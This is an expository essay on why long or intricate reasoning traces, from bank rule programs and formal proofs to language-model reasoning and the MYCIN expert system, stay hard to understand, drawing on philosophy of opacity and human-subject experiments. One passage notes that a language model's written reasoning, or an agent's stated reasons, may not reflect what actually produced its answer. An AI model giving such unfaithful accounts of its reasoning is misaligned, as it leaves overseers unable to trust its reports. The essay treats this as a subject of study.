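# How Complexity Makes Visible AI Reasoning Hard to Understand, and What Decomposition and Simplification Can Do

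## What it means for reasoning to be open to view but not understood

Many computer programs, and some artificial intelligence (AI) systems, reach their results through explicit intermediate steps that people can record and read. The working of such a system is a *deliberative process*, and the record of its steps in one run is a *trace*. A reader can learn why a loan application failed, or why a theorem holds, by reading the trace if it is short and simple. Long or intricate traces are often hard to understand, because there is more to read than anyone has time for, or because the parts, though each is clear by itself, combine in ways that nobody can keep track of.

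Philosophers of science and computer scientists call this problem *opacity*. Two obvious approaches to try are *decomposition* and *simplification*. Decomposition divides a process into parts that people can understand or check separately and then put back together. Simplification replaces the process, or its trace, with a shorter one that keeps what matters for a stated purpose.

### Four processes with readable steps

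A bank might decide on loans with a program made up of a few thousand if-then rules, such as "if the applicant missed two payments last year, add ten points of risk". The bank's staff wrote every rule. For each application, the program applies the rules whose conditions are met, one after another, until it prints "grant" or "refuse". The trace is the list of rules it applied.

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can verify that every step follows from the earlier ones. Here the proof itself is the trace, and it can be far too long for anyone to read.

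A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. In a comment on Schliesser (2026), *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, a reader who signs as SusanC described testing a model as a filter for explicit sexual content. The model let through invented texts in which the characters were only implicitly attracted to each other. Its written reasoning showed that the texts passed because the instruction mentioned explicit content and they contained none. Anyone who wanted romance plots blocked could see which instruction to change.

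In a pipeline of agents, several language models work in sequence. One might gather documents, another draft a report from them, and a third check the figures. A *stage* is a group of steps that has its own task and passes its output to another group. The trace is everything the agents wrote, including the messages between stages.

A neural network's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. A network also works in steps, since it multiplies and adds, and a computer could log every multiplication. But while a reader can judge a rule in the loan program or a line of a proof, they could only check the arithmetic in a line of that log, such as 0.0137 × 2.4 = 0.03288. Developers usually have all the weights, as Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, and they are often the first to ask for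 further explanation.

### Humphreys on opacity and transparency

Much of the later discussion starts from two definitions in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a paper about simulations in science. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of the "epistemically relevant elements of the process", where "epistemic" means "concerning knowledge". It is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

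A process is opaque to someone who has missed even one relevant element. For example, a million-step trace is still opaque to someone who has worked through 999,999 of its steps if the remaining step is relevant.

Humphreys conceded that which steps are relevant can depend on the reader, since a step in a proof may be part of the justification for one reader and trivial enough to drop for another. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, turned this into a dilemma in which a simulation is not opaque whether it is divided into large steps or small ones. If it is divided into a few large computations, a scientist can know the outcome of each. If it is divided into single additions, it becomes doubtful that each addition is relevant. Beisbart discusses a repair by Durán and Formanek, who tie opacity to justification and call a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand.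 This avoids the dilemma because no way of dividing the process makes the whole of it checkable by hand. They borrowed the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, whose proof needed a computer to establish a property of more than a thousand configurations.

Beisbart considers even this too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems better for deliberative processes, because a reader could confirm every line of a long proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

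In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) equated *transparency* with the ability to decompose what happens between input and output into "modular steps". Each step must be "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination" with the rest (quoted in Greif, *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*). This definition makes decomposition the test of whether people understand a process.

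A reviewer has to check the pieces together as well as individually. Suppose one of the bank's rules waives the income test for any applicant with a guarantor, and another allows any existing customer to be a guarantor. Each rule looks sensible, so a reviewer who checks them only one at a time will approve both, even though together they allow two customers with no income to guarantee each other's loans.

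Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* treats modular decomposition as one route to what she calls structural transparency, which is knowledge of how a program's code carries out its algorithm. In her view, this requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result, not just being able to read it. She distinguishes this from knowing which algorithm the program carries out, and from knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. A trace mostly helps with this last kind of knowledge.

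Creel also corrects Humphreys on speed. He had described simulations as too fast, as well as too complex, for people to follow. She replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow live, yet people can understand it afterwards. A trace therefore solves the problem of speed but not of length. The time needed to read it can still matter, though. Schliesser describes opacity as the inability of the person responsible for a decision to survey the steps in a timely manner. By that description, a trace that takes a day to read is opaque to a loan officer with ten minutes for each file.

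### In practice, in principle, and to whom

A process is *opaque in practice* when it is open to inspection but too long or intricate for the people concerned to follow with the time and ability they have. It is *opaque in principle* when no human could understand it by inspection, however hard they tried.

A reasoning trace can be fully visible and still be too long for one person to understand, even if every step in it is understandable. At ten seconds a step, a trace of a million steps takes about 2,800 hours to read, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. A trace of a billion steps takes about 1,500 years. If 1,500 readers divided it up, they could finish in a year, but each would know only a tiny part of it.

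Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, list reasons why people may be unable to understand a system, either in practice or in principle. In practice, a model may have too many nodes and connections for anyone to examine, or its developers may retrain it every few weeks, so that each version is obsolete before anyone can finish reviewing it. In principle, the mathematics or natural laws behind a system may be unknown, its layers may have no meaning that humans can identify, or it may rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can tell afterwards which code ran. Unknown mathematics can become known, however, and a log of the rewritten code would remove much of the uncertainty about what ran. Of the in-principle reasons, only the lack of identifiable meaning in the layers looks like a lasting barrier, and better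 tools may make even those layers easier to interpret.

Opacity in principle also differs from Humphreys's essential opacity. Zednik takes "impossible" in Humphreys's definition to mean impossible in practice, because of limits on time, money and computing power that better methods of analysis can ease. Greif similarly holds that opacity is essential to the extent that people have no realistic way to overcome their constraints. A billion-step trace can therefore be essentially opaque to everyone alive even if nothing in it is beyond human understanding.

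How opaque a process is depends on the reader. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro distinguishes what a person knows from what they are capable of knowing. A person's knowledge changes, so a process that is opaque to a new employee in January may be clear to them by June, but the limits of what they can know set a minimum opacity that no amount of study will reduce. Opacity varies by degree between that minimum and full opacity. It also depends on the reader's purpose. In Zednik's example of a system that assesses loan risk, a bank teller needs to know what kind of value goes into each field, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to know the variables that come between input and output.

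Schliesser says that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on the circumstances. He was answering a commenter who asked whether the commenter's own mountain bike and refrigerator are opaque, since he didn't know how they work. Beisbart suggests that when people call a process opaque without saying to whom, they can be taken to mean opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability.

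### What it takes to follow a model

Computer scientists met the same problem in machine learning, where people praised models as "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three things that people might mean by a transparent model. *Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one question in a medical model picks out patients with high blood pressure. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

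Lipton left "reasonable time" undefined. He argued that this does little harm because human capacity is so limited that sensible readings of the phrase differ by only a few orders of magnitude. He concluded that neither rule-based systems nor decision trees (flowcharts of questions that end in a prediction) are intrinsically interpretable under any of these readings. An unwieldy list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

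Wood and Rebera leave symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, out of their discussion because they consider it generally transparent. That is fair for a system of fifty rules, but not for one of fifty thousand. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) explains that with a very large number of simple rules, nobody could work out the decision just by thinking.

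Lipton also noted that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the model's size and the other on the length of a single run. The two can differ greatly. A decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions reaches a decision after twenty answers, so an applicant can follow her own case in a minute. But the full tree contains 2²⁰ − 1 questions, a little over a million. An auditor who wants to know whether any path leads to refusal because of an address has to check all of them, so a short trace of one case is of little help to her.

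*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's terms, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But the meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed. Lipton used it for the learning procedure, while that paper and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* use it for the path from input to output. The newer sense fits deliberative processes well. Under it, a rule program that people can read but not follow is algorithmically transparent without being simulatable.

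*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) goes further and ranks the three, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is not quite right under Lipton's definitions. Anyone can compute a formula with three weights and three inputs by hand, which makes it simulatable, but it isn't decomposable if the inputs are labeled only x₁, x₂ and x₃ and nobody can say what they stand for. A person can therefore work through a model without understanding it, although complexity makes both harder.

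### Complexity among the causes of obscurity

A process can be hard to understand for reasons other than complexity. Jenna Burrell (2016), as summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Secrecy hides a process from people who might otherwise understand it. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is closed because a company owns it, and its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle. Technical illiteracy can be overcome with training or help from someone who is trained. Complexity remains an obstacle even when the owner has published everything and the reader is an expert.

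Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, extend the list to eight sources in three groups. The architectural group, which stems from the system's structure, contains complexity and foreign representation. The analytical group contains missing skills, missing tools and a lack of resources such as time or money. The socio-technical group contains dependence on other people's expertise, lost knowledge (as when the last programmers of an old language retire) and intentional concealment. They divide complexity into two dimensions, the number of elements in a system and the interactions between them. They also describe a variant in which the relevant information is simple but buried under a mass of material, which they count as concealment if somebody buried it on purpose.

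Such a list is useful because each source calls for its own remedy. Law or reverse engineering can deal with concealment, and deliberate simplification can deal with complexity. Foreign representation covers the unreadable weights of neural networks, where the form of the information, and sometimes its content, is alien to people. The remedy there is to translate the information into human concepts, where a translation exists.

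The eight causes do not include the possibility that a report on a process may be wrong even when nobody intends to conceal anything. We therefore need to distinguish *legibility*, which is how easily a reader can follow and check a trace, from *faithfulness*, which is whether the trace reports what really produced the result. Lipton touched on this when he asked how an explanation of an algorithm's decision could be "proven correct and not merely appeasing". A trace can have one property without the other, as when a soothing paragraph is legible but false or a complete log is faithful but illegible.

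In the loan program, faithfulness is almost automatic because the log records the operations that led to the decision. A formal proof is faithful in the same way, since its lines are exactly what the computer checked, though they need not show how anyone found the proof. A language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful. The model takes its own earlier text as input for what comes next, so the text can influence the answer, but the weights might have led to the same answer without it, for reasons the text does not state. Lipton similarly remarked that people readily explain their decisions in words that are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached them. In a pipeline of agents, the messages between stages are what the next agent received, but an agent's stated reasons for writing them may be unfaithful.

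A separate question is whether one can rely on a process without understanding it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that one can for some methods in astronomy.

The bank example shows that removing one obstacle to understanding does little to remove the others. Suppose the bank keeps its 4,000 rules secret, some of them use a score that a small neural network computes from the applicant's covering letter, and the refusal notice gives low income as the reason when the deciding rule concerned her postcode. A court then makes the bank publish everything, so the applicant has 4,000 rules, a file of weights and a notice that is still false. The bank replaces the notice with a faithful log of the 300 rules that fired in her case, but she can't follow it, and it includes a letter score of 0.31 that no rule explains. The bank then replaces the network with a checklist that a clerk fills in. Every step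 is now public, true and in plain words, but she still has to follow 300 of them, from a rulebook of 4,000. Cutting the rulebook to five rules at the start would not have helped either, because the bank would still have kept those rules secret.

The remaining complexity takes three forms. A process may have many steps, so that readers run out of time or lose track before the end. It may have many stages, so that an error in one is noticed only several handovers later, by someone who never saw where it came from. Or its rules may interact, which can happen even in a short process, as it did with only two rules in the example of the loans that guarantee each other.

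## How many steps a person can follow

The loan applicant with 300 rules to follow can keep only a few things in mind at once and has limited time to read. Even if every step is easy, she will occasionally get one wrong.

### Keeping things in mind

*Working memory* is the small amount of information a person can keep ready for use while thinking. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, observed that people can repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard. The number depends little on what the items are. In one experiment he described, people remembered about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable words, although each word carried roughly ten times as much information as a digit. He concluded that the limit applies to *chunks*, familiar units a person treats as one thing.

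People can get around the limit by learning bigger chunks. A trainee telegraph operator first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, and eventually whole words. Miller also described how Sidney Smith practiced renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5, until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who studied the same codes for five or ten minutes also improved, but less than the experimenters expected.

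Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, lowered the estimate to about four chunks, measured when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Psychologists still disagree about the number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, cite results from other tasks that put it above six, and their own experiments suggest that some of the gap comes from what researchers count. They argue that in one common test, people use one unit of attention to carry out the task itself, so they remember one fewer object.

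Whether the limit is four or seven hardly matters to someone reading a trace of 300 steps. She can look back at the page, so she doesn't have to remember most of it, but she still has to relate several things to each other in her head.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues measured how many things people can relate at once. They showed 30 academics graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, having a guarantor might help a loan applicant only if she is under 25 and the loan is small, which involves three variables. The academics had to complete sentences describing what the graphs showed. Their speed and accuracy dropped significantly between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news summary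 of the study, the academics were used to reading data of this kind, yet some reported that they "just lost track".

People normally avoid this limit by splitting a problem up. Halford and colleagues chose interactions because all the variables have to be considered together, which makes them hard to split. So the length of a trace is a poor guide to how much it strains working memory. A thousand steps are tedious to follow but need little memory if each uses only the result of the one before. A trace of six steps can be harder if the last step depends on all five of the others at once.

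Readers can also attach the right value to the wrong thing. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people memorise lists of words. They made more errors as the lists got longer, and their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list, very rarely words that weren't on it. Someone reading the bank's log might remember the scores 0.31 and 0.13 but swap them.

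### Reading time and the arithmetic of checking

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 40-word step takes about ten seconds to read once. A loan officer could read about 60 such steps in ten minutes, but 300 would take her 50 minutes. Checking a calculation takes longer than ordinary reading.

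The officer will also make mistakes. If she judges each step correctly with probability *p*, and her mistakes are independent of each other, then she judges all *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, that chance is about 50% for 69 steps, 37% for 100 steps, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. To have a 90% chance of judging 1,000 steps without a mistake, she could be wrong only about once in 9,500 steps.

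How much this matters depends on what she is doing. If she works through the process by hand, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so *p*ⁿ is roughly her chance of reaching the result by the right route. Her mistakes matter less when she is checking a finished trace. Suppose the trace has 1,000 steps and one is faulty. She has a 99% chance of catching it. She will almost certainly object to some good steps too, about ten on average, but she can clear most of them on a second look. If 100 of the steps are faulty, though, her chance of catching all of them falls to 37%.

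The formula also assumes that she is as careful at step 900 as at step 9. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), two groups of 40 and 220 people worked out the hidden rules of a series of puzzles. As the session went on, they started answering sooner and became slightly less accurate. Even a modest decline adds up over a long trace. If the officer's error rate rises steadily from 1% to 3% over 100 steps, her chance of judging them all correctly is 13%, compared with 37% if it stays at 1%.

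Mistakes are not independent when one misunderstanding causes several of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she misunderstands a term, that ten of the 100 steps use it, and that she makes no other mistakes. Her average error rate is still 1% per step, but she has a 90% chance of getting all 100 steps right. She is less likely to make any mistakes than the formula predicts, but the result is worse when she does, because she gets ten steps wrong in the same way and they will look consistent with each other.

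A second reader helps less if both readers tend to make the same mistakes. If each independently misses 1% of faulty steps, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* found that people who failed its puzzles often arrived at the same wrong answer. Two officers with the same training may well misread the same rule in the same way, and the second would then catch far fewer of the first one's errors than this calculation predicts. We can't estimate how many fewer from the puzzles, because working out hidden rules is a different task from checking written steps.

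### Experiments with small models

Around 2018 and 2019, several research groups measured how well people cope with models whose workings they can see. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* by asking people to run models by hand. They paid 1,000 people on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a basic addition test and said they had tried their best.

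Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) and a tiny neural network. The regression and the network came as worksheets of multiplications and additions. The inputs were two to five meaningless numbers, and the answer was always yes or no. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, but gave no blanks for redoing the calculation.

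| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give about 50% in each of the first two columns and 25% in the last, so these results overstate how many people followed the models. The 54% for the neural network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If everyone who got lost on the first input guessed, only about one person in five worked through the network, and a little over half worked through the tree.

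Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on a given input. In their worked example, following a tree through five levels takes 17 operations and following it through ten takes 32. Participants took longer as the number of operations grew, for every type of model, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Decision trees were the only type for which accuracy clearly fell as operations increased, but the other two types covered a narrower range of counts, which may have hidden a trend. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations. They saw no trees or regressions of that size, so the failure could be due to the length of the calculation or to something about neural networks.

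Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared different ways of making an explanation more complex. The researchers wrote short sets of rules about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions.

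In the experiment on length, the rule sets had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because people were told to put accuracy before speed and could take longer over the harder questions. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with a time limit, which are closer to the situation of a loan officer with a queue of applicants.

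One result seems to contradict the advice to break reasoning into named pieces. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines may have made the rules harder to scan. Another possible reason is that each question concerned a different alien and came with new definitions, so people had little chance to get used to them. Miller's telegraph operators, by contrast, benefited from chunks they had practised until they were automatic. Learning a name may therefore be worth the effort if it appears 500 times in a long trace, but not if it appears only twice.

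### When seeing the workings hides a mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better use of a model if they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk used a model's predictions to help them estimate what apartments had sold for. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. On ordinary apartments, all the versions gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

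The two-feature formula multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000, added $1,000 per square foot, and subtracted $260,000. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, people would have been somewhat more accurate on average if they had copied the model's prediction instead of adjusting it.

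The last two apartments the researchers showed were unusual. One, which they invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000, or 1,516,000 dollars. With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at 816,000 dollars, so the two extra bathrooms add 700,000 dollars. The formula shows where that money comes from, but people who saw it stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction.

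The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the American average, in case New York prices had confused participants. The result was the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before seeing the model, and there was no such difference. The researchers suspected that people in the earlier experiments had been too busy with the numbers in the formula to notice how strange the apartment was.

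A follow-up experiment with another 800 people tested this *information overload* explanation, using only the two-feature model. Half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who didn't, as before. With the warning, people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

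This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because a warning that points straight at the problem would help people who missed it for any reason, including those who trusted the price because they could see the sum behind it. "Overload" may also be the wrong word for a formula with three numbers, which is within even Cowan's estimate of working memory. Distraction seems more likely, since the formula gave people something to look at other than the apartment. The case for overload is stronger for the eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, people who could see its formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, deviated most from its good predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that pattern only after they had the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

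The University of Queensland (2005) had warned of a related danger when it announced Halford's results. An overloaded worker may simplify the task and leave something out, particularly under time pressure or when circumstances combine in unusual ways. An apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom is a mild example of such a combination.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that used six features. Those who saw graphs of how each feature affected the prediction were not significantly more likely to choose to use the model, which agrees with the earlier finding that visible workings do little to make people follow a model. Permission to adjust the model's predictions did make people more willing to use it. The study had no deliberately misleading cases like the odd apartments,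 so we can't tell from it whether the graphs would have made mistakes harder to spot.

People cope well when the rules are short and the question is easy. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a study of simplified models for loans and fraud detection, 92–100% of responses correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. These scores are far higher than those in Slack's experiment, but identifying the effect of one condition is much less work than running a whole model. Finance and risk staff preferred a "directional" rule, choosing it in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers preferred rules that award points, choosing them in 72%.

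### From paid participants to experts

Most of the people in these experiments were members of the public who earned a few dollars for a short session. Some wanted to finish quickly, and Lage and colleagues discarded more than half of their recruits for failing the practice questions. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well a mathematician would follow a proof or an auditor would follow the bank's rulebook. Experts have chunks that newcomers lack. An estate agent, for example, would probably notice a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat without any warning. Experts can also take weeks, make notes and ask colleagues.

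The researchers who designed the apartment experiments show what experts can do. They read the formula, saw that it overpriced extra bathrooms, and chose the odd apartments accordingly. Seeing the workings helped them because they had time and were looking for a weakness, while their participants had to estimate a price and move on to the next apartment.

Expertise does not remove the limits, however. Halford's academics were used to the kind of graph they were shown and still could not handle five variables at once. Even an expert who rarely makes a mistake on a single step will probably make one somewhere in a long enough chain. A reader who makes one mistake in 100 steps, on average, has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without error. An expert who makes one in 1,000 has the same chance of getting through 1,000 steps, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000.

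That figure is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments read close to 10,000 steps, or even a few pages of a language model's reasoning. The largest models took a little over 100 operations, and the longest rule sets had about ten lines. Experts might do better than the formula predicts on a long process, since they can skip routine steps and notice when a later result contradicts an earlier one. They might also do worse if they get tired or skip a step that only looks routine.

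## How simple rules combine into behaviour that is hard to predict

Even a very short process can mislead someone who reads every step with care. Take three rules for granting a benefit, where the first rule that applies settles the case and anyone whom no rule covers gets nothing:

1. Grant if the applicant is over 65.
2. Refuse if the applicant's income exceeds 30,000.
3. Grant if the applicant is disabled.

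A 70-year-old who earns 40,000 gets the benefit, because rule 1 applies first. If we swap the first two rules, she gets nothing, even though their wording is unchanged.

Rule 3 seems to cover every disabled applicant, but a disabled 50-year-old who earns 40,000 never gets that far. In third place, the rule helps only disabled people who are 65 or younger and earn 30,000 or less. Nothing in its wording tells the reader this. The three rules can stand in six orders, which amount to four different policies:

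| Order of the rules | Aged 70, not disabled, earns 40,000 | Aged 50, disabled, earns 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income, disability | Granted | Refused |
| Disability, income, age | Refused | Granted |
| Income first | Refused | Refused |
| Income last | Granted | Granted |

Anyone can work out why an applicant succeeded or failed when there are only three rules, but with a long ordered list of rules, finding the shortest complete reason can be hard even for a computer.

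The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of rules. Three rules form three pairs, but 1,000 rules form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need more than four years of full-time work, and at the same pace the groups of three would take about 1,400 years. Most of these combinations are harmless. For example, a rule about mortgages and a rule about student loans may never apply to the same person. But the reviewer doesn't always know which combinations she can skip, because the wording of two rules doesn't always show whether they affect each other.

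### How rules affect each other

Order matters in real schemes too. US nursing homes sort residents into groups by the care they need, and one resident may qualify for several. VHCA's *Calculation Guide 48 RUG IV* (2024) describes two ways to choose between them. One takes the first group on a ranked list for which the resident qualifies. The other finds every group for which the resident qualifies and compares them by a number for how much care each typically uses. Someone who had read all 48 group definitions would still not know which group a resident would be placed in without knowing which method the home used.

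Rules form a chain when the conclusion of one satisfies the condition of another. Suppose one of the bank's rules counts anyone who lives at a customer's address as part of that customer's household. A second rule treats household members as customers, and a third lets customers skip the identity check. A stranger can then skip the check by giving a customer's address. This result requires all three rules, so a reviewer who had checked every pair would have missed it.

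Exceptions make a rule depend on what the other rules have failed to establish. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) gives an example from MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. One rule suggested two possibilities for how an organism responded to oxygen. MYCIN tried it only after all the ordinary rules on the subject, and it applied if those rules had not settled the question and the culture was more than two days old. Anyone who added an ordinary rule that settled the question for some organisms would therefore switch off the older rule in those cases, without editing it and perhaps without knowing that it existed.

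Separate rules can still interact when they add points to the same total. Upturn's *Calculated Need* (2026) explains that people in Missouri need 18 points on an assessment to qualify for home care. Suppose one answer is worth three points. Nobody can tell how much that question matters by reading it alone, because the three points make no difference to someone who has 10 or 20 points from the other questions, but they qualify someone who has 16.

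These problems get worse when new people add rules, because they may use a shared term differently from the people who introduced it. In MYCIN, the term "significance" gradually came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. Clancey points out that the program's advice can stay just as accurate, as long as each new rule has the effect its author wants. But the vague rules were harder for other people to understand and change.

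### Answering "why" and "how"

MYCIN was one of the first *expert systems*, programs that give specialist advice by applying knowledge collected from human experts. An earlier one, DENDRAL, helped chemists work out the structure of molecules in the 1960s. Its rules could contradict each other, so early versions might propose that a molecule was an ethyl ketone after ruling out ketones, the family that includes ethyl ketones. Its developers fixed this by arranging the rules in family trees, so that ruling out a family also ruled out its members.

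MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted its rules to have a simple, uniform format and be easy to change. They also thought doctors would not accept the program's advice without reasonable explanations. Many rival programs calculated probabilities without following an expert's steps, and users found them hard to understand.

MYCIN started from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection, and worked backwards. It looked for rules that could reach the goal, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and asked the doctor questions along the way. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how it recorded this search in a *history tree*. The tree contained each goal, the rules MYCIN had tried to reach it, and the condition at which any unsuccessful rule had failed.

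In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule that would use the answer. MYCIN had already established three facts about the organism. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, the rule gave strong evidence that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moved one level up the tree and showed the rule that used the family to identify the organism. HOW moved down the tree to show how MYCIN had established a fact. For one of the three facts, MYCIN cited another rule. For a different fact, it replied that the doctor had supplied it in answer to question 11.

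Randall Davis, who developed this facility, also built TEIRESIAS, which Bench-Capon and Coenen list among tools for debugging rules. An expert who disagreed with one of MYCIN's conclusions could use the same kinds of question to trace it back to the rule they thought was wrong, and then correct that rule.

These explanations were faithful because the history tree contained the rules MYCIN had applied. They also spared the doctor from reading the whole rulebook, since each question brought up one rule. This was often what an expert needed to find a bad rule, but it was much less useful to someone who wanted to learn how to diagnose an infection.

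### What the replay left out

William Clancey worked on GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students by reusing MYCIN's rules and their explanations. He found it "completely surprising" how little the explanations could help a student.

The expert system MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it did not contain the reason, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. When a student asked why the rule existed, the program could only repeat it or show where it was used. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he wrote an essay in 1975 about why this simple rule was so difficult to understand. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance if a child might die of an infection that tetracycline would cure.

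In another example from Wallis and Shortliffe, MYCIN's rule for combining carbenicillin with a second antibiotic did not include the fact that the two drugs work better together against certain serious infections. Experts already knew this, but a novice might need to be told, and MYCIN did not adapt its explanations to the person asking.

The program's strategy was missing as well, and here the order of conditions inside each rule mattered. One rule about alcoholism had five conditions:

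1. The patient has meningitis.
2. The only available evidence about the cause is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions in the MYCIN rule held, there was some evidence for two particular bacteria. The conditions look alike in the rule, but only the fifth is evidence about which bacterium it is. The first three establish the context, and the fourth prevents questions about alcoholism when the patient is a child.

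MYCIN checked the conditions in a rule from first to last, so their order affected its behaviour, even though the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic. About 40 rules for bacterial meningitis began with similar conditions, so MYCIN determined whether the patient had an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. This is a sensible strategy that moves from the general to the particular, but nobody had written it down as one, so MYCIN had nothing to print when a student asked about it. Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing diagrams of how the rules invoked each other.

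The order of the rules, by contrast, had no medical significance. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543). A student who noticed the order of these questions might look for a medical reason that didn't exist. The trace didn't show which of its features reflected an expert's judgment and which were accidents of numbering.

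Davis had already tried to make strategy explicit through *meta-rules*, rules about which other rules to try first. One, for pelvic infections, put rules that mentioned enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules that mentioned another type of bacteria. Clancey thought this was still too specific. It was based on a general principle, that a doctor should consider common causes first. A system with a separate meta-rule for every infection would repeat that principle many times without stating it.

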